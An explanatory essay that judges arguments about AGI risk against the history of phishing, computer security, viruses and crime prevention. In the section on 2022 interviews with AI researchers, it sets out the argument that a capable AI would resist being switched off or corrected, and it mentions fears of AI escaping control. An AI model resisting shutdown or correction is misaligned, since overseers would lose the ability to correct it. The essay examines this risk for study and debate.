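# Judging the risks of future AI by the history of phishing, computing and other technologies

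## What does the comparison with phishing claim about AI?

People who argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often reason from earlier technologies, such as cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Nobody can examine such a system yet, so history is one of the few sources of evidence.

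The comparison with phishing claims that we probably can't foresee the dangers of AGI now, just as people in 1940 couldn't foresee the dangers of computers. Phishing is tricking people into giving up passwords, money or access by posing as someone they trust, usually by electronic message. Someone listing the dangers of computers in 1940 would be unlikely to have included it, because it depends on networks, personal accounts and a large public that uses both. Phishing spread only in the mid-1990s, when, as *Early Phishing* (2011) recounts, loose groups of mostly teenage users took passwords and card numbers from subscribers to the online service AOL.

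Some people conclude from this that unknown dangers are coming and the world should prepare, while others conclude that detailed worry is pointless until the world can identify a specific danger, so it should wait.

### One fact, two conclusions

The phishing example is a common form of argument more than any one author's thesis, and similar arguments have been published on both sides. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They use the comparison to explain why they look only so far ahead. The futility of prediction would be no comfort if AI could leap far ahead in a short time, but they reject this idea, known as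 "fast takeoff", and give that as another reason for looking no further.

Darren McKee, who wrote a book on the threat of superintelligence, reasons the other way in Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023). He cites *The Economist*'s guide to 2020, which a professional team compiled in late 2019 without mentioning a pandemic. He concludes that an enormous event can catch almost everyone off guard within months, and that being unable to imagine something is a poor reason for thinking it won't happen.

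The same fact serves both sides because it concerns only the limits of foresight, not how much harm a surprise will do. The case for preparing also requires that some surprises are too damaging to learn from, and that some precautions work even against dangers nobody can name. The case for waiting requires that the surprises will be survivable and that safety work will be cheaper or better later. Each conclusion depends almost entirely on these added assumptions, and the choice of example can introduce them unnoticed. Phishing is a nuisance and a serious crime, but societies live with it. Someone who picks it as the typical unforeseen harm is already hinting that the harms of AGI will be bearable, just as someone who picks a pandemic is hinting that they won't be.

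A third inference, sometimes implicit in the other two, is that there probably won't be a disaster because nobody can describe one convincingly. *Charitable Reads of Anti-AGI-X-Risk Arguments, Part 1* gives a good reply from the history of natural resources. Many famous predictions of shortage, including those about food and peak oil, were wrong in their specifics, but Nauru did run out of phosphate and Britain did run short of timber for ships. Despite its scepticism, Advisor Perspectives' *Was the Unabomber Right About the Dangers of AI?* (2023) makes a point compatible with this reply. It argues that before September 2001, somebody could have declared unlocked cockpit doors the greatest risk facing humanity and turned out to be right, but only by speculating until one guess came true. Both essays give reason to distrust specific scenarios, but neither settles how likely a disaster of some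 kind is.

You can be confident of an outcome without knowing the details. McKee gives the example that he would lose a chess match against the best program in the world, though he could not say how. Some researchers worry about AI in roughly this way. According to AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put more weight on the general argument that AI systems will become very powerful than on any particular story. The phishing comparison only slightly weakens a view like Hilton's, but it is a much stronger objection to a detailed forecast of how a catastrophe would unfold.

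### Analogies and base rates

In an analogy, people reason from a known case, called the source, to an unknown case, called the target. Here the source is computers and the target is AGI. The inference is only as good as the similarity between the two in whatever produced the outcome, so a shared trait such as running on electricity is not enough to support it.

Another method uses many past cases at once. A forecaster assigns the new case to a set of past cases, called a reference class, and estimates how likely an outcome is from its base rate, which is how often it occurred in that set. For example, an insurer estimates the chance that a house will burn down by looking at a large number of similar houses and counting the fires. McKee uses insurance as an example of forecasting that works, and contrasts it with AGI, for which there are no earlier cases to count.

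One can always widen the class until it has members, for instance to "powerful new technologies", but the answer then depends heavily on who draws the boundary. Historical comparisons can suggest very different futures for AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had compared AI in education with handheld calculators. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that pairs thirteen possible dangers of superintelligence with historical cases, includes the British colonisation of Australia, in which a technologically stronger society took the land of a weaker one and treated its values as negligible.

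### Five arguments from history

Most uses of history in this debate are versions of five arguments. The table lists each in a form its supporters could accept.

| Argument | Premise | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unforeseen harms | Major new technologies have brought harms that nobody imagined beforehand. | AGI would be a major new technology. | AGI will probably bring harms that nobody has imagined. |
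| From coping | Societies dealt with the harms of earlier technologies as they appeared. | The harms of AGI will appear at a pace and on a scale that leave similar room for correction. | Societies will probably deal with the harms of AGI as they appear. |
| From false alarms | People have usually overestimated the dangers of new technologies. | Present fears about AI are of the same kind. | People probably overestimate the dangers of AI. |
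| From prematurity | Nobody can usefully make a technology safe before knowing how engineers will build it. | Nobody yet knows how engineers will build AGI. | Trying to make AGI safe is of little use for now. |
| From no precedent | The history of earlier technologies is a guide to a new one only if they are alike in the ways that matter. | AGI differs from every earlier technology in those ways. | That history is a poor guide to AGI. |

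The argument from unforeseen harms has the most modest conclusion, since a harm can be unforeseen and still minor. Surprises can also be welcome. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor lists things that people who thought hard about AI did not foresee. One was that a popular chatbot would let the general public feel how fast AI was advancing, which made it much easier to ask governments for action. An argument for preparing also needs the premise that unforeseen harms could be grave.

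Bill Gates was a well-known advocate of the argument from coping. "We didn't ban cars", he wrote in 2023; societies adopted speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws instead. His version credits regulation, which people who want to leave AI alone tend to omit when they borrow the argument. By August 2026, he was rejecting self-regulation for "the most dangerous tool ever invented" and calling for mandatory reviews of AI systems that could help someone design a pathogen (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to To Vima, he changed his mind because AI had improved faster than he expected and companies had carried on past warning signs that he once thought would make them cautious. In other words, he had come to doubt that societies would have as much opportunity to correct AI's harms as they had with cars.

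The economist Robin Hanson gives a fuller defence of coping in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. If AI develops like energy or transport, he writes, many competing suppliers will offer systems of similar and gradually growing ability, and people will mostly deal with problems as they appear. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would quickly notice and replace it. For larger failures, he points to existing remedies such as liability insurance, and to the long experience of firms and armies with managers who stop obeying their owners. He accepts that his argument would fail if AI advanced in jumps big enough for one system to suddenly overpower all the others, but he considers jumps of that size out of line with the history of innovation.

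Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute raises a different difficulty in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017). Conn points out that a badly swung hammer hurts one person and a plane crash can kill hundreds, and that people learned from both kinds of mistake. But people can learn this way only if enough of them survive the mistake. They could therefore fail to cope even with a technology that develops gradually, if its worst failures were bad enough.

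The argument from false alarms also has a precedent in computing. *Mocking AI Panic* recalls newspapers in the mid-1940s warning that the new "electronic brains" could turn from a controlled monster into "the monster in control", and comments that history is repeating itself. This complicates the phishing comparison a little, because some people in that decade did worry about computers, and their fear of losing control to the machine is close to what many people fear from AGI. Counting past alarms cannot by itself settle whether the old fear was mistaken or merely early. Even so, researchers who worry about AI can see some merit in the argument. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, one of them, who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, granted that the evidence is weaker and more speculative than costly policies usually rest on.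 The researcher also conceded that someone who accepted arguments of this type might have to accept many other strange-sounding ones.

The computer scientist Michael Littman gave the best-known analogy for the argument that work on AI safety is premature. He said that proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI is like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". His objection is narrower than "too soon to worry", because he accepts raising awareness and scoping out possibilities. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes Littman and replies that the analogy is poor, because AI systems already operate in the world and people can study them. Yann LeCun makes a similar comparison with jet engines, which engineers made safe by building and testing them. Hanson adds an economic reason for delay: money invested now will pay for much more analysis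 later, when the details are known. That advice is sound if the later analysis still comes before the danger.

The argument from no precedent weakens historical grounds for worry as well as for reassurance. If the history of technology is a poor guide to AGI, it is a poor guide both to whether people will cope with AGI and to whether AGI will bring unforeseen harms. Nobody can consistently call AGI unprecedented and also use that history to predict such harms. McKee comes close to doing so, since he draws a lesson from the pandemic and also calls AGI "literally unprecedented". The inconsistency can be avoided if the lesson is about human forecasters, who will be much the same people whatever they are forecasting. *AGI as a Black Swan Event* takes roughly this approach. It treats AGI as an event that past data could not predict, and its reference class is forecasts rather than technologies.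 It cites bad guesses by eminent inventors, including Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was fifty years off two years before it happened.

### What AI researchers said in 2022

These arguments also come up in conversation with people who build AI. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 of them. The main study, which Gates (2022) described in a talk that June, covered 86 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates recruited them with a cold email that did not mention risks from advanced AI. Gates published the other 11 interviews separately as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Six were with more conference authors, and five were with people Gates chose because their opinions on safety seemed especially useful. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates often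 argued back. They are better evidence of how researchers reason when challenged than of what the whole field believed.

Gates asked when the researchers expected AGI, which the question described as AI with the cognitive capacities to be a chief executive. Then came the alignment problem. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its makers or users did not intend, and Gates asked what people thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Opinion was divided. Among those who rejected the argument, a common answer was that the problem would be solved in the normal course of AI development, though this heading covered a very mixed set of replies. Others said that:

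- developers would test systems and catch the faults before release;
- nobody would design the system's objective in such a dangerous way;
- humans have alignment problems too;
- alignment does not have to be perfect.

The first two answers, the normal course of development and testing, apply the argument from coping to work in the laboratory. Gates found the first puzzling and doubted that companies had the right incentives for it to come true. The deeper disagreement was over trial and error. Gates argued that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. A capable enough system might then resist correction, and its makers would get only one attempt. The researchers were noticeably less willing to accept this step than the argument about designers' intentions. If they were right, engineers can go on learning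 from failures as they always have, but if Gates was right, this method, which made earlier technologies safe, could stop working when people most need it.

Some researchers replied that it is hard to predict the failures of future systems before they are close. Gates, though worried, was "quite sympathetic" to this and made an argument much like the phishing comparison. People who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning, the method behind today's systems, so they could hardly have made much progress on safety. Gates said it would make sense to wait if AGI were 300 years away, but was against waiting because Gates thought it might be 10 to 40 years away.

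People who agreed with the argument about designers' intentions were not always alarmed. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a computational neuroscientist completely agreed that such systems would fail to do what their designers intended, but expected life in fifty years to be "the same news with a different veneer" and thought general AI was at least fifty years away.

Since these interviews, some specialists have moved towards the view that ordinary progress will be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself concludes that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved.

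### What does not exist yet

As of December 2026, AI systems write software, do advanced mathematics, hold conversations on almost any subject and carry out long tasks with little supervision. No system can yet take over nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and none is a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people in all areas. According to Malwarebytes, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% but describes the risk from current models as low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems.

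Estimates of how long the gap will last vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and recommended a mix of work that would be useful whether AGI came next year or after 2040.

Definitions of general AI add to the confusion. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus was asking when "weakly general" AI would arrive. The conditions included an above-average score on a school mathematics exam and skill at an old Atari game. A system could meet conditions like these and still be far from able to do nearly all intellectual work.

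AGI does not yet exist in 2026, just as networked computers did not exist in 1940, but researchers today can run precursor systems, meaning existing AI systems that may show something about more capable ones to come, and watch how they fail. Nobody in 1940 had a small, primitive internet on which to try cheating users. How much precursor systems help depends on whether engineers build AGI out of systems like these. If they do, the claim that nobody knows how AGI will be built is no longer quite true, and the argument from prematurity is much weaker.

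## Could anyone have foreseen phishing?

Nobody in 1940 could have described phishing, but plenty of people knew the kind of fraud behind it. Whether phishing counts as an unforeseen harm depends on how much detail a forecast has to get right. Swindlers were winning trust with false stories long before computers, and callers were apparently asking computer users for their passwords by 1975. The teenagers who phished on AOL mostly brought this fraud to a new setting and, a little later, automated it with a program.

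### Fraud before the internet

In the "Spanish prisoner" fraud, a swindler sent the victim a letter about a rich person held in a Spanish jail under a false name, and asked for money to free the prisoner in return for a large reward. Once the victim had paid, the swindler reported new difficulties that required more money. Some accounts date the trick to the 1580s, and the French detective Eugène François Vidocq described a version of it in his memoirs in the early nineteenth century. Fraudsters later ran close variants of the scheme by fax and email.

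Other swindlers worked face to face. In New York in the late 1840s, a well-dressed man named William Thompson would greet wealthy strangers as if he knew them, chat briefly, ask whether they had the confidence to lend him their watch, and then leave with it. The *New York Herald* called him the "confidence man", and the term came into common use.

Thompson took watches and the letter-writers took money, but a phisher usually wants a secret that gives access to something else. Telephone fraud came closer to this. In the early 1970s, hobbyists known as phone phreaks made free calls by imitating the tones that controlled the telephone network, and some also rang telephone company employees and posed as colleagues. *Exploring Historical and Emerging Phishing Techniques and Mitigating the Associated Security Risks* (2015) traces the "ph" in "phishing" to the phreaks.

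When many people began to share one computer, a caller could use the same pose to get a password. In 2005 a contributor to TELECOM Digest, an online newsletter about telephones, recalled that by 1975 it was already a known trick to claim to be from the computer centre, working on the person's account, and ask for the password. The newsletter's editor remembered an office in the early 1980s where a poster behind the credit bureau terminals warned staff that no supervisor or executive would ever make such a request. Both were recalling events from decades earlier, so the exact dates are uncertain.

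Better evidence comes from 1975, when the MIT computer scientist Jerome Saltzer collected real cases for his students in *Case Studies of Protection System Failures* (Saltzer, 1975). On one early shared system, users could send messages to the human operator, and the system printed a banner above each message to show where it came from. A user could start a message with enough blank lines to push the banner out of sight, then add a line that looked like an instruction from the system itself. In another case, a friendly team of testers mailed a military installation a tape holding an altered operating system, with a doctored copy of the manufacturer's latest covering letter. The staff installed the altered system, and a few days later the testers showed that any user could now take over the machine.

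So computer professionals fell for someone posing as a trusted sender about twenty years before AOL's customers did, but few people would have heard about it. Saltzer circulated his note as an informal working paper, asked others not to cite it, and disguised some of the cases to avoid embarrassing anyone. He also remarked that many failures people had told him about only in the strictest confidence turned out to be well known from other systems.

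Most histories credit the first description of phishing to Jerry Felix and Chris Hauck, who presented a paper called "System Security: A Hacker's Perspective" at a 1987 conference of Hewlett-Packard computer users. Cisco's *Security History* (2023) starts its timeline there. It is unclear how many people who repeat this credit have read the paper. Triulzi (2021), in *Looking for a 1987 paper*, asked a mailing list on the history of Unix for a copy after finding only references to it online. It also seems doubtful that the paper was first, given the telephone calls and Saltzer's cases. Another possible precedent dates from 1984, when Murray Turoff of the New Jersey Institute of Technology challenged a young programmer, Bob Michie, to find a weakness in a conferencing system there. Michie succeeded with what may be one of the earliest documented phishing attempts.

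### How an early AOL attack worked

AOL sold households access to chat rooms, messages and other online services, and charged by the hour. Koceilah Rekouche, who wrote *Early Phishing*, was a 16-year-old user in 1994 when another hacker, Dave Lusby, taught him a way to get free access. It had five steps:

1. The attacker opened an account with a made-up card or bank number, or used an account stolen earlier, so that he stayed anonymous.
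2. He gave the account a screen name that looked official, for instance one suggesting the billing department.
3. He wrote a message in which AOL customer service supposedly needed to verify the member's password or card details.
4. He found a "New Member Lounge", a chat room where AOL placed people on their first few visits, and opened the list of those present.
5. He sent the message privately to each of them, then moved to another room and repeated the process until AOL staff closed his account, usually in less than five minutes.

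Many of the targets had only ever been online for a few minutes. AOL closed fake accounts when it tried to check their billing details, so stolen accounts, which real customers paid for, were worth more. Some customers learned of the theft only when they got a large bill.

Rekouche was stealing passwords in 1994, while AOL's credit card checks were still lax. *Detection and Prevention of Smishing Attacks* (2025) is therefore at best incomplete when it says that attackers turned to stealing passwords because AOL began to check cards properly in about 1996. Rekouche's is one participant's account, written some seventeen years later, but its dates fit the other records. He put the word "phishing" into software in January 1995, and according to *Defending against Phishing Attacks* (2017), the word appeared in a hackers' newsgroup a year later and in a media warning in 1997.

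AOL foresaw part of the problem, or at least noticed it early. It blocked screen names that contained words such as "billing" and "account", so attackers misspelled them, for example by using a zero in place of the letter O. But AOL gave its customers little or no warning in 1994 and for most of 1995, and it lacked the automatic billing checks that much smaller online services were using. Its wish to grow was a bigger obstacle than ignorance. Kathy Ryan, a vice president, acknowledged that handing out the company's software so aggressively could lead to "throwaway" accounts, and said AOL had made a business decision that the benefits outweighed the disadvantages.

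The scale of phishing was harder to foresee than the trick itself, because somebody who understood the trick in 1994 would still have had to predict that a teenager would automate it and give the program away. Rekouche thinks only a few people were running the scheme in 1994. In January 1995 he released AOHell, a free program that sent the messages automatically and could reach 200 to 300 people before AOL cut it off. He designed it for people who knew almost nothing about computers, included a help file that explained phishing, and advertised it in chat rooms for teenagers. By September there were dozens of similar programs, and attackers used AOHell in thousands of attacks that year. Hackers came to treat stolen accounts as a currency, and *Exploring Historical and Emerging Phishing Techniques* quotes a rate of ten accounts for one piece of hacking software.

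### Three levels of prediction

A forecast of phishing could have been more or less specific. The most general version is that fraud will move to any new channel that carries value. A narrower version is that fraudsters will pose as an authority to obtain passwords and similar credentials. The narrowest is that they will pose as AOL staff in private messages to new members.

The general forecast for computers was in print by 1970. In *Security of Computerized Information Systems*, Turn and Petersen (1970) surveyed the threat of "electronic crime" against computers that people could access remotely, though they were thinking more of criminals copying, altering or destroying files than of criminals tricking users. The table shows what an informed person could plausibly have predicted in each year.

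| Year | Fraud will move to any new channel that carries value | Fraudsters will pose as an authority to get passwords | They will pose as AOL staff in private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Predictable for post and telephone, but few people had reason to think of a calculating machine as a channel | The pose was familiar, but computers had no passwords to steal | Not predictable |
| 1970 | Predictable; Turn and Petersen discussed electronic crime | Predictable by someone who knew both shared computers and telephone tricks | Not predictable, since households had no online services |
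| 1987 | Obvious | Already happening by telephone | Partly predictable, since some households used online chat, though not yet under AOL's name |
| 1995 | Already happening | Already happening | Already happening, though the number of attackers could still surprise people |

The general forecast is the safest, but an engineer cannot tell from it what to build. AOL could have used the forecast about its service to decide exactly which screen names to block, but nobody could have made that forecast until the attacks were about to start. The forecast about impersonation is the most useful because people could make it years ahead and act on it. The office with the poster had done so by the early 1980s, using only a sheet of paper.

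Some protection against phishing was possible even without foreseeing it. *System Implications of Information Privacy* (Petersen and Turn, 1967) recommended passwords that work only once, as one of several defences for shared computers whose lines outsiders might tap. A thief gets much less from such a password, whether he overhears it or talks somebody into revealing it. So this precaution against wiretaps, proposed decades before phishing had a name, would probably have helped against phishing too.

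### Early warnings about insecure computers

Phishing may have been unusually easy to foresee, because fraud is so old. Self-copying programs and break-ins through faulty software had no such obvious precedent, but people foresaw a good deal about them too.

Phishing was hard to foresee at first because few people could use a computer. Schafer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that early computers stood in locked rooms where only trained and authorised staff could touch them, so almost everyone would have said there was no security problem. That changed in the 1960s, when many people began to use the same machine at once, often over telephone lines. By April 1967, Ware was already asking in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* whether a foreign intelligence service might find it worthwhile to target a computer network.

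Later that year Willis Ware, of the RAND Corporation, took charge of a task force on the subject for the US Department of Defense. He edited its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware 1970), which covered wiretaps, dishonest insiders, unauthorised terminals that could take over a user's session, and "trap doors", hidden ways past a system's controls. The task force thought the most serious risk in the software was probably incomplete design, meaning loopholes that the designers had not foreseen. Operating systems were too large for anyone to test every condition, so some unusual action by a user could open a gap. The task force made a fairly good prediction of where such harm would arise and why, even though it could not identify the specific loopholes.

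Their list of deliberate attacks did not include a stranger asking a user for a password. They were thinking about classified information and the government and contractor staff who handled it, and noted only in passing that civilian systems had similar problems.

The report's influence is disputed. The government classified it because officials worried that readers would take it for government policy, although according to the Defense Science Board's original printing it contained nothing unknown to computer experts. It stayed classified until 1975, and RAND reissued it for a wider audience in 1979. Ware (2000) said that it had launched computer security in the Department of Defense and eventually elsewhere. But Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote that it had not had the intended impact. He thought it might even have done harm, because a system could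 meet its criteria and still be insecure. Both may be right, since Anderson was writing two years after the report and Ware thirty.

James Anderson, a consultant, wrote his study for the US Air Force with a panel of specialists. The panel worried most about malicious users, people with legitimate access who write programs to seize control of the machine. According to Anderson, designers had only considered a benign environment and had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of their customers were. Yet every known attempt by a "tiger team", a group of testers hired to break in, had succeeded. He concluded that a system has little chance of becoming secure unless its designers plan for security from the start. The panel also described the Trojan horse, a useful program with hidden hostile code, and forged software updates that operators would install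 because they looked genuine. It knew of no malicious trap door in the software of the time, so this part was a forecast.

Anderson's warning changed some of what engineers built. From 1973 the Air Force and the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, developed operating systems around a small core that controlled all access to data. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell judged that Multics, a shared system that Schell had helped to test in the 1970s, had been more secure than the systems in use almost thirty years later. But the personal computers that most buyers got in the 1980s lacked effective access controls, so any program could change the others. Anderson's panel had advised the Air Force, and the companies that later sold computers to the public had no obligation to follow that advice and little commercial reason to.

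The theory behind the computer virus is older. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. The machine would need a coded description of itself, a part that builds whatever the description specifies, and a part that copies the description into the new machine. He wanted to understand how living things and complicated machines could arise, not to warn about sabotage. Hardly any computers existed at the time, and there was no shared software for a hostile program to spread through. His work contained much of the logic of a virus, but it had no visible effect on how engineers protected computers.

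Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, demonstrated computer viruses in practice. One of his advisers told the Los Angeles Times, in *A University Professor's 'Startling' Experiments Began It All*, that they had thought viruses might be a will-o'-the-wisp. The idea was not entirely new. Kopriva (2024), in *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*, traces the word "virus" for a malicious program back to 1970.

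Cohen had the idea for his experiment on 3 November 1983 and finished the first virus after eight hours of work. With the administrators' permission, he hid it in a new program that displayed files as diagrams, and announced the program on a shared Unix computer's bulletin board. When users ran the program, they also ran the virus, which could then spread to other programs they were allowed to change. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports that he ran five trials and gained full control of the system in under an hour each time. The average was under 30 minutes and the fastest under five. The virus infected even the programs of users who knew about the attack. Cohen had expected the attack to succeed, but its speed surprised him.

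In July 1984 he tried a virus on a Univac computer that followed the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules from the Air Force's security work. The rules keep secrets from leaking to people with lower clearance. They do not stop someone with high clearance from running a program written at a lower level, so the virus spread to higher levels without exploiting any bug. The rules were a precaution against a known danger, and unlike one-time passwords, they gave little protection against a new one.

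Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, also proved that no procedure can identify every virus without error. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and infects other programs only if the procedure declares it clean. Either answer would then be wrong. An imperfect detector can still be useful.

Cohen foresaw that viruses would be easy to write and would spread through networks. His experiments could not show who would release them, when, or how much damage they would do. The experiments did lead to some sensible advice, such as giving administrators a separate account for everyday work, because he found that administrators tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them. But the managers of the Unix computer reacted to his results by banning all further security experiments, including work that might have helped track viruses. At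 another site, the security officer would not even read his proposals. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, took him more seriously, and an article in its internal journal treated the threat as very real.

### How much of this is hindsight?

The history of computers only partly supports the argument from unforeseen harms. Informed people imagined the general kinds of harm, often years ahead, but missed the details, the timing and the scale. By analogy, AGI would probably cause harms of a kind someone has already described, but in a surprising form. This is less alarming than the original argument in that people can prepare for a kind of harm, but more alarming in that AOL and the computer manufacturers had the relevant information and mostly did not act on it. The analogy is weaker for AI systems that pursue aims of their own. People could predict phishing because they had known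 thieves and their motives for centuries, and nobody has a comparable record for such systems.

A sceptic can reply that the general forecast only looks easy now. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The hard part of predicting in 1940 that fraud would follow value onto computers would have been guessing that calculating machines would carry messages between strangers. Anyone who searches old reports for warnings will also tend to pick out those that resemble what later happened. Petersen and Turn also worried about outsiders picking up the radiation that processors give off, a spying risk that was irrelevant to new members in AOL chat rooms.

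Part of this objection fails because Ware, Anderson and Cohen wrote before the harms were widespread, so hindsight cannot have shaped what they said. Their warnings were not obvious at the time either. The designers Anderson criticised thought deliberate attack was unrealistic, and Cohen's own advisers had doubts about viruses. About thirty years after Ware's 1970 report, *Ware to Start?* recommended it to students because the problems it identified were still valid, although the computers it described were no longer in use. But a few good warnings cannot show how reliable warnings were in general. To find that out, someone would have to collect all the warnings from one period, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true.

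The sceptic is mostly right that nobody could have foreseen phishing in 1940. The best forecast anyone could have made then was that if computers ever carried money or secrets between strangers, fraud would follow. That forecast would have had no practical use for another twenty years or so. By the time AOL was opening accounts without checking people's identities, computers were plainly being used this way.

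## How do new technologies create new crimes, and how well have societies coped?

Societies have mostly coped with phishing by tolerating the losses. Americans report losing more to online crime than ever, yet they keep using email and online banking because these are worth more to them than what they lose to fraud. The argument from coping is right about the past if coping means only this. Most of the reasons phishing stayed bearable still apply to criminals who use AI, though less reliably, but few would apply to an AGI that nobody could control.

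### Old crimes in new forms

Criminals often take up an invention soon after everyone else does. According to *Policing Digital Crime*, typewriters gave nineteenth-century blackmailers more anonymity, and by the 1920s the FBI had learned to examine typewritten letters for clues. Bank robbers began to use cars soon after the public could buy them.

In *Virtual Criminality* (2001), the criminologist Peter Grabosky argued that computer crime is basically the same as familiar crime, or "old wine in new bottles", though he accepted that the technology's efficiency might be unprecedented. His view fits phishing well, since swindlers had already used the same kind of impersonation by letter and telephone.

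Others think that efficiency changes more than Grabosky allowed. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops lists features that make networks unusually well suited to crime, including global reach, anonymity, automation and the chance to take a negligible sum from each of very many people. He quotes a reply that even if the wine is old, there is "an awful lot of wine in very many, differently shaped and capacious bottles".

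To help sort these cases, David Wall, another criminologist, proposed asking what would remain of a crime if the computer network were taken away. A burglar who looked up an address online could still commit the burglary. A fraudster who emailed a million people could still commit fraud, but would reach far fewer victims. Shutting down a website by flooding it with traffic would be impossible. Phishing is like the emailed fraud. Without computer networks, swindlers would still have had the post and the telephone, but no teenager could have sent the same lie to hundreds of strangers within minutes.

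The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2021) makes a similar point in *The Coming AI Hackers*. He argues that computers change the speed, scale and scope at which people exploit rules of every kind, from tax codes to stock market rules. A remedy that works against one fraud can therefore fail against a million.

### The crime harvest

The British criminologists Ken Pease and Paul Ekblom used the term "crime harvest" for a common sequence in which a new product spreads with little protection, offenders exploit it heavily, and its makers then add protection. Ekblom (1997), in *Gearing Up Against Crime*, gives the example of mobile phones, which thieves stole at extremely high rates when they were new. He explains that designers normally think about customers who use a product as intended and seldom look at it as a thief would. Protection added later is never as efficient as protection built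 in from the start.

A crime harvest can go on for some time because the product is profitable despite the crime. Small shops with a counter and attentive staff were very hard to steal from. Supermarkets put the goods within everyone's reach, and for a while their owners could afford the extra theft because they sold so much more. AOL made much the same choice in the 1990s when it kept handing out accounts it knew people would abuse.

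Ekblom was certain that every preventive measure would eventually become obsolete. The Victorian-era American bank burglar George Bliss bought new combination locks to study them, and invented a small wire device that he hid under the dial. When he came back a night or two later, marks on the wire showed him which numbers the staff had used, and he only had to find the right order. But defenders can also win for long periods. Ekblom's *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles* describes how better alarms denied safecrackers the undisturbed time they needed, and those who could not get expensive equipment and expertise had to give up.

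Ekblom describes the usual outcome as a rough and temporary balance. Defenders reduce crime until going further would mean giving up too much money, freedom or privacy, while offenders commit more of it until the risk and effort are no longer worthwhile. Coping, in this sense, means reaching a level of crime that people will tolerate, which lasts until a new technology upsets the balance.

### Car theft before and after immobilisers

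The fall in car theft is one of the clearest successes. From 1998, the European Union required every new car to have an immobiliser, an electronic lock that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Police in England and Wales recorded close to 600,000 vehicle thefts a year in the early 1990s, but about 80,000 in 2013–14.

The immobiliser can't explain the whole fall in car theft, because many other crimes fell over the same period and carmakers also fitted better locks and alarms. In *The Engine Immobiliser*, the economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard (2016) isolated its effect in the Netherlands by comparing cars built before and after the rule. They estimated that it reduced car theft by nearly half, after accounting for thieves who switched to older cars, and that each prevented theft cost about €1,500.

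The change was slow. Ekblom put the half-life of Britain's cars at ten years, so thieves could still find unprotected ones long after the rule came in. Attempted thefts fell later than successful ones. Some thieves seem to have kept trying and failing for a while, and later groups of teenagers were probably discouraged from starting.

Carmakers then introduced keys that work from inside the owner's pocket, and thieves learned to pick up the signal and relay it to the car. By 2023 the police figure had risen back to about 130,000. That is still less than a quarter of the peak, so the protection has lost only part of its value.

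Carmakers had a great advantage over anyone trying to stop phishing because they could redesign what thieves had to defeat, whereas nobody can redesign the human judgement that a phisher has to defeat.

### Thirty years of defences against phishing

Companies have added protection against phishing in several rounds. The table lists the main ones, with the approximate date each started to reach many people.

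| Date | Defence | What it achieved | How attackers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | AOL told customers that its staff would never ask for a password | Gave people a simple rule to follow | Posed as banks and shops instead |
| 2006 | Major web browsers warned users about known fake sites | Shortened the useful life of each fake site | Opened new sites more quickly |
| 2011 | Large email services offered a second login step, usually a code sent to a phone | Made a stolen password much less useful by itself | Built fake sites that asked for the code too and used it at once |
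| 2012 | Email companies adopted a shared system for rejecting forged sender addresses | Made it harder to copy a company's exact address | Used similar addresses or took over real accounts |
| 2014 | Technology companies introduced security keys, and later passkeys, that work only on the genuine site | Left users with no password or code to give away | Looked for accounts without them, or persuaded victims to send the money themselves |

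Security keys are probably the nearest equivalent to the immobiliser, because they work even when the user falls for the trick. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it had confirmed no takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. Training seems to achieve much less. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained and untrained staff fell for the emails at rates that differed by only 1.7% on average.

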